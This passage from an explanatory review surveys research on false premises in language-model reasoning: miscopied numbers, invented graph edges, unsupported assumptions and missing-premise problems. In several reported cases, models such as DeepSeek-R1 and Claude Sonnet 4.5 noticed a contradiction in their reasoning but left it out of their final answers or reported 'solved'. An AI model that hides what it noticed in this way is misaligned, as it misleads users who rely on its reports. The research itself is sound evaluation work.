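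But the label is probably wrong. Marla's indecision makes her stay open-ended, and the chain correctly concludes that she has no definite plans to leave. Mishra and colleagues themselves mention her "ambiguous plans" when they explain why Colorado is the right answer. The chain still scored zero for correctness because it was judged to have reached a right conclusion from false premises.

Two other chains about Marla contain real errors. In one, Mistral-7B wrote that her intent to stay "for the duration of her program" could make Colorado her domicile. GPT-4o rightly flagged this, since the actor's case shows that a stay of fixed length is not enough. Marla doesn't have that intent in the question either, because she might drop out. The other chain goes from the six-month lease to the false conclusion that Marla has no open-ended intention to stay, and ends with Montana. The human annotators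 also called this a misinterpretation, but they were more exact in their note, where they wrote that the lease alone is not sufficient.

Some of the prompts also omit part of the relevant law. One question asks what the Supreme Court required in *Mullane*, a 1950 case about notifying people of a lawsuit. The passage explains the Court's general standard but omits its ruling on who must receive individual notice, because the question tests that ruling. GPT-4o stated that the ruling covered everyone whom a reasonable investigation could identify, but it covered only those whose names and addresses the bank already knew. All five models got this question wrong. GPT-4o can't have borrowed its false premise from the passage, so "misinterpretation" would describe the error poorly.

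### Mistakes planted in the question

The law students' questions were sound. To see what models do with unsound ones, Li and colleagues built PCBench, a set of 1,200 mathematics problems ranging from school exercises to olympiad level. GPT-4.1 planted one of four kinds of mistake in each:

- **A contradictory premise:** a school has twice as many boys as girls, and also three times as many.
- **A contradictory inference:** a statement conflicts with what follows from the others, like Mariah's 182 yards.
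- **A flawed partial solution**, which the model has to complete.
- **A flawed full solution**, followed by a question about something other than the mistake.

Fifteen models received three versions of each problem: the original, one with the mistake, and one with the mistake plus an instruction to check the premises and report any errors. One of the fifteen, o3-mini, also judged, in its "high" setting, whether each reply identified the mistake.

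On average, the models objected to 26% of the flawed problems unprompted and 66% when told to check. The best unprompted rate was 40.5%, for DeepSeek-V3. OpenAI's o4-mini had the widest gap, objecting to 4.0% unprompted and 74.2% when told to check. These models could often find the mistake but did not look for it, or did not report it, unless asked.

The models noticed contradictory premises most often. They noticed contradictory inferences less often, presumably because that requires a calculation, and flawed partial solutions were the hardest to notice. The rate at which DeepSeek-V3 noticed flaws unprompted also fell with difficulty, from about 48% on the easiest problems to 29% on the hardest.

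In some cases, a reasoning model noticed the contradiction but left it out of its answer. DeepSeek-R1 went back and forth over Mariah's yarn and wrote that the two figures conflict. It then dismissed the quarter of a skein as a distraction and answered 364 yards for Mariah and her grandmother together, without mentioning the conflict. On the easy problems, planted mistakes raised the average length of DeepSeek-R1's replies from 956 to 2,590 tokens. *MMPCBench* (2026), a similar benchmark that combines images with text, includes a case where Claude Sonnet 4.5 noticed a contradiction between image and text in its reasoning, but its final reply did not match that reasoning.

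The rate of objection measures what models report, not whether they reasoned from the false premise. In one example, the partial solution gives 20% of $75 as $30. DeepSeek-V3 used the correct figure, $15, and reached the right total, but its reply counts as a failure because it didn't mention the mistake. Given the contradictory numbers of boys, the same model pointed out the conflict, picked "three times" and calculated an answer, which counts as a success. The benchmark also doesn't measure how often telling models to check makes them object to sound problems.

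### Objections from the models of 2026

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, paired each of 30 impossible mechanics problems with a solvable control that differed in a single statement. Two independent numerical solvers confirmed the answers to the solvable problems and that the others were impossible. Every reply had to include a status, "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt did not warn that a problem might be flawed.

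One pair describes a beam on a bed that can push the beam but not pull it. The data imply that the left end lifts by 3.49 mm, but in the impossible version a gauge shows it 2.84 mm lower than before. GPT-6-Astra rejected the problem because of this conflict. Claude Fable 5.1 also pointed out the conflict, but set the gauge reading aside, solved the corrected problem and reported "solved". Claude Sonnet 5 accepted the false premise and defended it, taking the reading as confirmation that the end had stayed down. Claude Haiku 4.5 built its answer on the reading.

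Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol rejected all 30 impossible problems. Opus 4.8 rejected 7, Sonnet 5 rejected 3 and Haiku 4.5 rejected 2. Problem-solving skill did not fully explain the differences. GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the impossible problems, yet on a separate set of 25 valid problems it solved 16, fewer than the 19 Opus 4.8 solved.

Three recent Claude models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, together failed to reject 12 of 90 flawed problems. All 12 replies mention the flaw, and 11 of them solve a corrected problem. PCBench would presumably count such replies as successes. Yang and Wang count them as failures because software that reads only the status would treat the original problem as solved, although an engineer who read the whole reply would learn about the flaw.

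The wording of the status also affects the results. When the researchers replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" in a later run and asked for the type of defect and a reason, Opus 4.8 rejected all 30 impossible problems, up from 9, but solved only 19 of the valid ones, down from 24. Some results also varied between runs. With the original wording, Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 impossible problems in three early runs, but only 12 in a fourth.

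Outside mathematics and engineering, recent models still miss many false premises. In *RPCBench* (2026), which tests models on requests for recommendations, 11 models detected about 52% of the flawed premises on average. When they detected a flaw, they usually located it and dealt with it reasonably well.

Some false premises contradict common knowledge rather than the rest of the prompt, so a model cannot catch them by checking the prompt for consistency. *RuozhiBench* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 677 such questions from a Chinese forum, such as why a laptop's fan is still loud after the user has pressed mute. The best of the models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, scored 62 out of 100. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a small model that runs on users' own devices. The model gave confident, invented answers to 69.1% of 110 questions with false premises, such as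 questions about things that do not exist. It wrongly refused only 0.7% of ordinary questions, so general caution would not explain the false-premise questions it did refuse.

### Wrong numbers and names

Even strong models sometimes miscopy, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in a few of the Sudokus. Few studies count these errors separately, but the available counts suggest that they are much rarer than misreadings.

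*Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives the most detailed count, based on a manual classification of Llama-3.3-70B's errors on 583 competition problems it failed. The model ignored a condition in the problem in 53 cases, added one in 31, and misinterpreted one in 27. It misread a figure, table or graph in another 69. Ignoring a condition often leads to the fourth failure of borrowing, because the conditions the model does copy are then not enough to support its conclusion.

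None of the 21 error classes is specifically for a number miscopied from the problem. In the 37 "transcription mistakes", the model derived the right result but put a different value in its final answer. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) demonstrates an extreme form of this in a very small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. When researchers placed a wrong number after a correct calculation, the model gave that number as its answer in 87% of trials. In both cases the model failed to carry over a result from its own reasoning, so these are not errors in taking premises from the problem.

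Copying errors have to be checked for separately, because the final answer would not show which kind of error a solution contains. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) uses problems with long tables of probabilities, from which the model must copy the values it needs. A language model checks each solution for copying, derivation and arithmetic errors, with a different prompt for each type. One solution printed in the paper gives 0.22 times 0.51 as 0.1112 instead of 0.1122, and a miscopied probability could have changed the result by just as little. In this case, rounding to two decimal places hides the error.

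*Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) draws a similar distinction for long multiplication. It lists recalling the wrong factor from the problem, miscopying a single digit, and miscopying an intermediate product as separate errors. Only the first is clearly an error in taking a premise from the problem statement.

A miscopied value is fairly easy to find when checking a solution. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 plant errors in correct solutions and asked several models to find them. Averaged over four checking tasks, GPT-4 detected an error in 98.6% of the solutions with a value that did not match the problem, but in only 68.1% of those with a calculation error. GPT-4 may have had an advantage because it had planted the errors itself.

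Misunderstandings of the question are harder for models to locate than calculation errors. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models looking for the first error in students' solutions placed misunderstandings much later than the step where they occurred, but did not do this with calculation errors. A likely reason is that the steps after a misreading can all be correct for the problem the student thought they were solving.

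## Hallucinated premises: facts with no source

Hallucinated premises that have no source are harder to judge than those that contradict their source. If a model miscopies a number, a reader can check it against the prompt. If a premise has no source, a reader can tell from the prompt only that it is unsupported, and it may still be true.

Researchers often use "hallucination" more broadly. *Are Large Language Models Really Good Logical Reasoners?* (2023) counts any fact that the context contradicts or does not verify, so a true fact from outside the problem would count. It finds hallucinations in 27.46% of the models' failures. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a scheme with six classes of hallucinated step, including calculation errors and logical inconsistencies, which are faults of inference. A hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret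 without knowing what the researchers counted.

### Inventions, distortions and bad inferences

Graph colouring gives simple examples. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some of which are joined by lines, called edges. The task is to colour the vertices so that no edge has the same colour at both ends.

Suppose the prompt lists two edges, A–B and B–C, and allows two colours. Making A and C red and B blue solves the problem. A model that believes there is also an edge A–C will reason that A, B and C must all differ, so two colours are not enough. The proof is valid, but its answer is wrong because the prompt contains no edge A–C. Small changes in the wording would change the diagnosis:

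| What the model writes | What it is |
|---|---|
| "The edges are A–B, B–C and A–C" | A hallucinated premise with no source, which adds a constraint |
| "The edges are A–B and A–C" | Probably a distorted copy, with A–C in place of B–C |
| "Suppose A–C were an edge" | An assumed premise |
| "A–B and B–C are edges, so A–C is an edge" | A wrong inference from two true premises |
| "Any graph with three vertices needs three colours" | A false theorem, stated as outside knowledge |

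The second row is only probable, because the model might have forgotten one edge and invented another. Numbers can also be either distorted or invented. If the model writes 50 apples, it has distorted a number when the problem gives 15, and invented one when the problem gives no number of apples.

The false theorem can count as a bad premise or a bad inference, depending on how much the model writes out. If the model states the theorem and applies it to the example, it reasons validly from a false premise. If it writes only "The graph has three vertices, so two colours are not enough", the premise is true and the inference is invalid, though the mistake may be the same.

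Human readers also find unsupported premises hard to label. In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), two lab members independently labelled 334 steps. They agreed less on whether a premise was unsupported (Cohen's kappa 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on whether an inference was invalid (0.73).

### Edges that the prompt does not list

Heyman and Zylberberg (2025), in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, gave reasoning models 500 graphs with eight vertices and asked whether four colours were enough. They generated 50 random graphs for each number of edges from 14 to 23 (the maximum is 28). Four colours are enough for 306 of these graphs.

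Every prompt listed all the edges. In the "Math" wording, the vertices were numbers from 0 to 7. In the "Friends" wording, they were eight people, from Alice to Heather, who did not want to wear the same colour of shirt as any of their friends. The researchers gave each model every problem five times in each wording. The models were OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, DeepSeek's R1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and a test version of xAI's Grok 3 Mini. The researchers ran o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort and Grok at two.

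Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on more than 10% of the colourable graphs in the Math wording and more than 20% in the Friends wording. At high effort, o3-mini and Grok made no errors in the Math wording, and only 2 and 5 errors respectively in 2,500 replies in the Friends wording. Every model except Grok at high effort erred mostly by calling colourable graphs uncolourable. Invented edges would produce this error, because each edge adds a constraint, while forgotten edges would tend to produce invalid colourings.

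To find invented edges, Heyman and Zylberberg searched the chains with hand-written programs and checked the apparent false claims themselves. Their counts are therefore approximate lower bounds. Gemini and o3-mini hide their chains, so for Gemini and for o3-mini at high effort the researchers searched the explanations that came with the answers. For each reply that wrongly called a graph uncolourable, they asked whether it would have been right if the invented edges had existed. These are the highest and lowest results that they single out:

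| Model | Wording | False "uncolourable" replies | Correct if the invented edges existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Friends | 16 | 15 (94%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Math | 39 | 33 (85%) |
| Grok 3 Mini, low effort | Math | 143 | 17 (12%) |

Invented edges explain nearly all of these errors for Gemini and DeepSeek-R1. Most of Grok's errors at low effort must have had another cause, unless the search missed many invented edges.

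A sample problem in Heyman and Zylberberg shows how one invented edge can make a solvable graph-colouring problem look impossible. The problem lists 21 edges and leaves seven pairs of vertices unconnected: 0–1, 0–2, 0–4, 1–6, 2–4, 3–6 and 5–7. Four colours are enough if 0, 2 and 4 share one, 1 and 6 share another, 5 and 7 share a third, and 3 has the fourth to itself. With an extra edge 5–7, however, vertices 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7 would all be neighbours and would need five colours, so a model that invents this edge can prove in one line that four are not enough.

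An extra edge 2–4 would also make the sample problem impossible, but any of the other five would leave it solvable. This is one reason many chains with invented edges did not lead to a false answer of "uncolourable". In other cases, the graph was uncolourable anyway or the model corrected the mistake.

### Why the last vertices?

The models invented some edges much more often than others. In the Math wording, the most common was generally 6–7, followed by 5–6 and, less often, 5–7. In the Friends wording, the most common was George–Heather, followed by Fran–George and Fran–Heather. These pairs had no special role in the random graphs.

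Heyman and Zylberberg suggest that models may represent numbers or orderings in a way that makes later items easier to confuse. They also suggest that models may not separate the prompt clearly enough from their own unfinished reasoning, which is less reliable. Neither suggestion has been tested directly.

The order of the list is another possible cause. The sample prompts give the edges in numerical or alphabetical order, and 5–6, 5–7 and 6–7 would be the last three entries in a list of every possible edge. A model that continued the pattern past the end of the list would produce these edges. Shuffling the list would test this. If the model is losing track of the list, writing out the problem before solving it might help.

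### Testing the cause from answers alone

A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, so an invented edge in the text might be a symptom of the error rather than its cause. Heyman and Zylberberg therefore ran an experiment that needs only the final answers. They built two new sets of 400 colourable graphs with 20 to 23 edges. In the first set, every graph has at least one missing edge that would make it uncolourable if added. In the second, 6–7 is always such an edge.

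If invented edges cause errors, the first set should produce more errors than the original graphs, and the second set should produce even more. Both increases occurred for almost all models and wordings. The first increase is weak evidence because the new graphs also have more edges on average than the originals. The two new sets have the same numbers of edges, so the second increase is better evidence.

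Another possible explanation is that the graphs in the second set are harder to colour, because every correct colouring must give vertices 6 and 7 the same colour. Renumbering the vertices so that the critical pair became 0–1 would show whether the pair's position matters, since renumbering does not change a graph's difficulty.

Other results count against difficulty as the cause. In an earlier paper, Heyman and Zylberberg had concluded that reasoning models are bad at searching through possible colourings, because the models failed more often on graphs that are hard to colour without backtracking. The new paper compares 711 colourable graphs with 19 or 20 edges. With the number of edges held fixed, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 made fewer errors on these harder graphs.

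The two strongest settings, o3-mini and Grok at high effort, also made errors on larger graphs, with error rates of up to a few percent on 500 graphs with 12 vertices and six colours. Most of their false "uncolourable" replies would have been correct if the invented edges had existed, but in the Math wording this was true of only 9 of Grok's 24. Both models most often invented the edge between the last two vertices. All these models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

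### Facts from outside the problem

Unlike graph colouring, many tasks require outside knowledge. An outside premise may be true and useful, false, or true in general but wrong for the problem at hand. Suppose a question is set in an imaginary country where people can sign contracts at 16. A model that applies the usual age of 18 has recalled a real rule but contradicted the problem. A remembered puzzle that resembles the one in the prompt can mislead a model in the same way.

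Models have some tendency to prefer familiar statements. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes 2023 research in which models judged whether one statement follows from another. The models sometimes relied on whether the second statement appeared in their training data instead of on the premise they were given.

Whether a true outside fact counts as a fault depends on the task. Yu and colleagues point out that such a fact is unsupported if the answer must be based on a given document. Where a model may use general knowledge, a claim is not false just because no source was found, so they use a third label, "unknown", for claims the evidence cannot settle.

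A model can introduce a false outside premise even when it knows the correct fact. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, gave 2,500 problems to two versions of Qwen3-4B. When an answer was wrong, a larger model looked for the faulty step and, if that step contained a factual error, turned the fact into a separate question for the small model. The small model answered this question correctly in nearly 70% of the hallucinated cases.

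The researchers conclude that the surrounding reasoning interfered with the model's recall of facts it had learned. That probably explains some cases, but a model that recalls a fact correctly only half the time could also get it wrong in the chain and right on the separate question by chance. Asking each question many times, with and without the earlier reasoning, would distinguish between the two explanations.

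Reasoning can also help models recall facts. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) finds that reasoning lets models reach correct answers they effectively could not reach otherwise. Writing more tokens gives the model more computation, and recalling related facts can lead it to the correct one. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) likewise argues that thinking mainly helps models find facts they already store.

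The related facts can themselves be false, and in *Thinking to Recall*, chains with hallucinated intermediate facts reached the correct answer less often. Nobody inserted the false facts, as Yu and colleagues note, so hard questions may cause both the false facts and the wrong answers.

### Does reasoning training make false facts more common?

Two studies from May 2025 compared DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model, with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. R1 did better in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues) but worse in *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng).

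| Benchmark | What the model has to do | V3 | R1 | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Recall facts, with questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4 | 23.8% | 28.5% | Yao and colleagues |
| TriviaQA | Recall facts | 76.8% | 79.0% | Yao and colleagues |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid common human falsehoods | 53.0% | 45.2% | Li and Ng |
| HaluEval-QA | Choose the correct one of two answers | 70.6% | 51.8% | Li and Ng |
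| HalluQA | Answer truthfully, in a test designed for Chinese models | 59.1% | 51.1% | Li and Ng |

The results may be compatible, because the benchmarks test different things. Reasoning training could improve a model's recall of facts and still make it worse at rejecting a plausible falsehood. Li and Ng also read 200 HaluEval questions that V3 answered correctly and R1 did not, and traced most of R1's failures to incorrect reasoning steps.

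Yao and colleagues think the training recipe matters. They compared 12 reasoning models with versions without the same training. The four trained on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning improved on both benchmarks. The three trained by reinforcement learning alone mostly got worse, and one fell from 45.4% to 15.5% on TriviaQA. The five trained only on worked examples got worse on average. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, cite this study as evidence that reasoning models consistently hallucinate more, a claim that leaves out the four that improved.

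Both studies' scores partly reflect failures other than false facts. Yao and colleagues report accuracy, which counts a reply with no answer the same as a false one. In one of the two failures they print, the model repeated itself until it ran out of space. In Li and Ng's study, a small model trained on R1's output scored 11.6% on HaluEval, where guessing would give about 50%, so many of its replies probably contained no usable choice. Li and Ng's results also include a counterexample, OpenAI's o1, which did better than GPT-4o on all three of their benchmarks.

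The compared models usually also differ in their data, rewards and other training. Yu and colleagues searched 58 sources for a controlled comparison in which a single change improved reasoning but reduced factual reliability, and found none. The trade-off may exist, but it is unproved.

*PhantomBench* (2026), which tests what models do when they lack the relevant knowledge, found that reasoning models hallucinated more than other models. The results suggest that longer reasoning at the time of answering is not the main cause, since a larger reasoning budget did not raise the rate, and gpt-oss-20b hallucinated less at medium effort than at low.

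*HalluWorld* (2026) checks models' claims against a simulated grid world. GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of 4.8% both without reasoning and at high reasoning effort. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% without reasoning to about 8% with it, and from 19.7% to as much as 27.1% on questions about causes. Turning reasoning off does not undo a model's training, so these results don't show how that training affects hallucination.

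### False facts in rewarded chains

*LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on the role of training. Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models on factual questions with a reward for the final answer. If a model wrote that Mount Everest is in Arizona but ended with the right answer, training reinforced the whole chain, including the false statement.

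The researchers extracted false facts from reasoning chains with correct answers and turned each into a four-option multiple-choice question with the false fact as one option. After the model had trained on such a chain, it chose the false fact 4.83 percentage points more often on average. For false facts from questions outside the training set, the increase was only 0.17 points. The increase was about as large when the model had retracted the false fact within the chain, and it was largest for the hardest questions. Training on a false statement therefore makes the model more likely to select it later, but the test doesn't measure how often the model would state it unprompted.

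This mechanism could supply many false premises, because between 27% and 55% of the sentences in the chains contained a false claim, depending on the model and the questions. GPT-4.1-mini labelled the sentences, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Rewards may also make models less likely to answer "I don't know," and a model that can't give that answer partway through a chain has to put something else in its place. When Atmakuru and Goyal added "None of the above" as an option, the models chose it 7.23 points less often after training on the false fact. Hu, Gu and colleagues cite two other studies in which reinforcement learning made models less likely to abstain, even on unanswerable questions.

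Li and Ng's mathematical explanation is less convincing. If a model answers correctly with probability *p* and the reward is 1 or 0, the variance of its training signal is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). They say this variance is extremely high when *p* is small, but *p*(1 − *p*) approaches zero as *p* does. The variance grows only relative to the square of the average signal. That ratio is (1 − *p*)/*p*, or 99 when *p* is 0.01. Training on hard questions is therefore erratic, but this is just as true of mathematics, where the same kind of training has greatly improved the models.

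They also argue that models must keep trying varied answers to find the rewarded ones, which raises the risk of hallucination, and that a model certain of a wrong answer gets no signal to change it. The second point explains why a false belief might survive training, but not why training would create new ones. Their practical result is more persuasive. Rewarding individual sentences that the evidence supports and penalising those it contradicts reduced hallucination more than training on the same data while rewarding only answers.

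Yao and colleagues tested whether models forget facts because training changes their parameters too much. The largest change they measured was in GLM-Z1-32B, whose factual accuracy rose, so the size of the change does not explain the losses. They favour the explanation that incomplete training damages a model's internal estimate of how likely it is to be right. As evidence, they report how well a small classifier could predict correct answers from the models' internal activity. But nine of the ten figures are identical to the same models' TriviaQA scores, and one is 15.5%, far below chance for a yes-or-no prediction, so the table probably repeats the accuracy results by mistake. Their only other evidence is that confidence matched accuracy less well in the three incompletely trained models they checked than in the versions without reasoning training.

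## Assumed premises: legitimate, unsupported and wrongly derived

A model adopts an assumed premise without support, but that is not always a fault. Many sound arguments start from a statement that the reasoner doesn't know to be true, or even expects to be false. Whether the assumption does harm depends on how the reasoner uses it afterwards.

### Supposing and discharging

Logicians call such a statement a *supposition*. The reasoner marks it ("suppose that..."), draws consequences from it and then *discharges* it, which means keeping only a conclusion that holds without it. There are three common ways to do this:

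- **Contradiction:** if a supposition leads to a contradiction, it is false.
- **Cases:** if several suppositions cover every possibility and all lead to the same conclusion, that conclusion is true.
- **Conditional proof:** if supposing A leads to B, then "if A, then B" is true, whether or not A is.

Knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, need this kind of reasoning. In one puzzle, Ada says that Ben is a knave, and Ben says that he and Ada are both knights.

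| Line | Statement | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suppose Ben is a knight | Supposition |
| 2 | Then Ben's claim is true, so Ada is a knight | Line 1 and Ben's claim |
| 3 | Then Ada's claim is true, so Ben is a knave | Line 2 and Ada's claim |
| 4 | Ben cannot be both, so Ben is a knave | Contradiction between lines 1 and 3, which discharges line 1 |
| 5 | So Ada's claim is true, and Ada is a knight | Line 4 and Ada's claim |

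Lines 2 and 5 both say that Ada is a knight, which is true. But line 2 depends on a supposition that is dropped in line 4, so the result has to be derived again in line 5. Checking the two lines against an answer key would not reveal this difference.

The puzzle also allows a proof by cases. If Ben is a knight, Ada is one too (line 2). If Ben is a knave, Ada told the truth, so she is a knight. Ben must be one or the other, so Ada is a knight.

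### Three ways for an assumption to fail

| Failure | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Silent assumption | "Ada is a knight, so Ben is a knave" | Nothing supports the premise, and the model does not mark it as an assumption |
| Undischarged assumption | "Suppose Ada is a knight. Then Ben is a knave. So the answer is Ada knight, Ben knave" | The model marks the assumption, then treats it as a fact |
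| False claim of derivation | "Ada accuses Ben, so we can assume that Ada is a knight" | The premise does not follow, because a knave could accuse a knight |

All three examples reach the right answer. To repair the undischarged assumption, the model could show that Ada cannot be a knave. If the puzzle is guaranteed to have exactly one solution, the model could instead check its answer against everything Ada and Ben said, and stop if the answer fits. The chain in the table never checks Ben's claim.

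GridPuzzle has two labels for assumptions. Label 3 covers assumptions about the clues, while Tyagi and colleagues use label 6, "wrong assumption", only for a premise that is worded as an assumption in the model's output but was "incorrectly derived". That description is odd, since a derived premise is not an assumption.

The definition makes sense if "assume" means "infer", as it often does in everyday speech. Label 6 would then cover false claims of derivation, which are worth noticing but are bad inferences rather than a separate kind of premise. If "assume" instead means "suppose", label 6 is just label 3 applied to earlier results instead of clues.

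The counts suggest that GPT-4o, which did the labelling, separated the two differently. Of the 104 steps with label 3, 97 had a right conclusion. Only 38 other steps in the whole dataset combined a wrong premise with a right conclusion, so at least 101 of the 139 steps with label 6 had a wrong conclusion. A model that refutes a false supposition reaches a right conclusion, while a model that keeps it as a fact will usually reach a wrong one. The labels may therefore roughly separate discharged assumptions from undischarged ones. That distinction would be useful, but it differs from the one in the definitions. Some of the 97 right conclusions could also be luck.

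### TruthQuest: suppositions in the models of 2024

Mondorf and Plank (2024), in *Liar, Liar, Logical Mire*, tested suppositional reasoning with TruthQuest, a set of 2,400 knights-and-knaves puzzles. Each puzzle has exactly one solution and three to six characters, whose statements range from simple accusations to "if and only if" claims. They tested six open models: three sizes of Llama 2, two of Llama 3, and Mixtral-8x7B. An answer counted as correct only if it identified every character.

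Most results were close to guessing, which would solve 13% of the puzzles with three characters and 2% of those with six. The best model, Llama-3-70B, solved 29% to 32% with three characters and 6% to 11% with six, depending on the type of statement. With eight worked examples in the prompt, it solved 60% of the easiest group but only 20% of the puzzles with six characters and the same types of statement.

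The researchers sorted the reasoning errors into six categories. In their examples, Pinky says that Greeny is a knight and Bluey is a knave.

| Category | Example | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| False statement reproduction | The model attributes a different statement to a different character | Distorted borrowed premise |
| Assuming statements to be true | Greeny is a knight because Pinky said so | Silent assumption that Pinky is a knight |
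| Misunderstanding truth and lies | Knights lie | Distorted rule of the puzzle |
| Misunderstanding logical operators | Pinky is lying, but the model misses some of the three remaining possibilities for Greeny and Bluey | Bad inference |
| Unjustified conclusion | Greeny is a knave, with no reason given | Unsupported statement |
| Unfaithfulness | Greeny is a knight, then later a knave, with no comment | Contradiction between steps |

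Two annotators read 360 replies from the Llama 3 models, and GPT-4 labelled a larger set. Llama-3-8B made many kinds of error and often misunderstood truth and lies. Llama-3-70B, given four worked examples, mostly failed to work out what follows when a statement is false. Llama-2-7B was the only model that often assumed that statements were true. So stronger models made fewer mistakes about what the puzzle said, and a larger share of their errors were in inference.

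"Unjustified conclusion", the category closest to a silent assumption, is one of the least certain. The annotators agreed well on it for Llama-3-8B (kappa 0.72), but no better than chance for Llama-3-70B with worked examples (−0.04). Kappa is unstable for rare errors, which may explain the drop. None of the six models was a reasoning model, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

### When the question omits a needed fact

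Some questions cannot be answered without an assumption. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, define a missing-premise problem as one that had a single valid answer until someone removed a premise. Such a problem may contain no false statements, unlike PCBench's questions, which have false statements planted in them.

*Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a question in which Olivia answers all ten problems in a contest and scores 29. Right answers add points and wrong ones subtract points, but the question no longer gives the point values. If a right answer adds 5 points and a wrong one subtracts 2, Olivia got 7 right. If the values are 4 and 7, she got 9 right.

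The researchers distinguish five responses to a gap like this and give each a score:

| Response | Example for Olivia's contest | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Silent hallucination | "7" | 0 |
| Explicit assumption | "7, assuming 5 points for a right answer and a penalty of 2" | 25 |
| Abstention | "The question doesn't give enough information" | 50 |
| Conditional answer | "(29 + 10*w*)/(*p* + *w*), where *p* is the reward and *w* the penalty" | 75 |
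| Asking | "How many points does each answer add or subtract?" | 100 |

"Silent hallucination" is another name for a silent assumption. The conditional answer is a conditional proof, because it discharges the unknown values by putting them into the conclusion. The low score for an explicit assumption reflects a view about helpfulness more than logic, since "7, assuming 5 and 2" is very close to "if the values are 5 and 2, then 7", and the reader can check the assumption.

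GPT-5 averaged 20.07 on the researchers' 274 problems, and the other models averaged between 4.11 and 12.32. Every response except silent hallucination scores at least 25, so these averages imply that GPT-5 silently filled the gap in at least 20% of its responses, Qwen3-235B (the next-best model) in at least 51%, and Llama-3.3-70B (the lowest-scoring) in at least 84%. These figures need caution because GPT-5's published scores on the six types of gap are all below 12 and so cannot average 20.07. The table must contain an error or mix two scales.

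### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

Fan and colleagues removed a number from each of 582 school mathematics problems and compared models' replies to the altered and original versions. A reply counted as abstaining only if it identified the gap and either declined to answer or asked for the missing information.

| Model | Abstained when a premise was missing | Average tokens, premise missing | Average tokens, original problem |
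|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.9% | 202 | 212 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 54.5% | 103 | 156 |
| o1 | 55.7% | 838 | 348 |
| o3-mini | 23.7% | 1,516 | 384 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16.5% | 3,246 | 1,226 |

The reasoning models wrote far more when a premise was missing, and all of them except o1 abstained less often than the two ordinary models. When asked only "What is the value of a?", DeepSeek-R1 wrote thousands of tokens and answered 2.

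In 95.5% of its chains, DeepSeek-R1 expressed doubt that the school problems were solvable, on average at about the second step. It then kept rereading the question and guessing what the user meant, so the long chains were not a search for a gap it had overlooked.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, found that models noticed missing information less often than in Fan and colleagues' study, but likewise often failed to abstain when they did. A Qwen3 reasoning model recognised the gap in 52.9% of its reasoning chains and abstained in 21.1% of its answers. For a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the figures were 45.3% and 18.6%. Both models therefore abstained in about 40% of the cases where they had noticed the gap. The two studies used different questions and models, and Fan and colleagues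 counted any passing doubt, so it is hard to say how often models recognise a gap.

An instruction to check for missing information raised abstention to 65.8% for the Qwen3 model and 52.7% for the smaller one. Training the models to judge whether a question is answerable before solving it raised abstention further, to 72.4% and 88.5%, but lowered their accuracy on complete problems by four to five percentage points.

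People seem to handle underspecified questions better than reasoning models do. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, analysed answers from 83 people, who recognised unanswerable questions well above chance and spent about as long on them as on answerable ones. Reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters abstained less reliably, although they needed at most about the first quarter of a reasoning chain to identify what was missing. The comparison favours people because they saw examples of both kinds of question and then chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", whereas the models had to abstain in a free reply, with only a warning that information might be missing.

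### Does reasoning training encourage assumptions?

A reward for correct final answers gives a model no incentive to abstain from answering. On the 20 datasets of *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. Tsvilodub and colleagues likewise found that reasoning models were worse at abstaining, relative to answering, than ordinary versions of the same models. They attribute this to the reasoning training, but the two versions of a model can differ in other ways too.

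Tong and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by training the same starting models in different ways. When they rewarded only right answers to complete problems, the score on missing premises fell from 22.81 to 8.66 for Qwen3-8B and from 29.20 to 5.29 for Qwen3-14B, but rose from 3.28 to 6.18 for Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers had first trained the two Qwen models on their own synthetic data, so the reward may have erased recently learned behavior.

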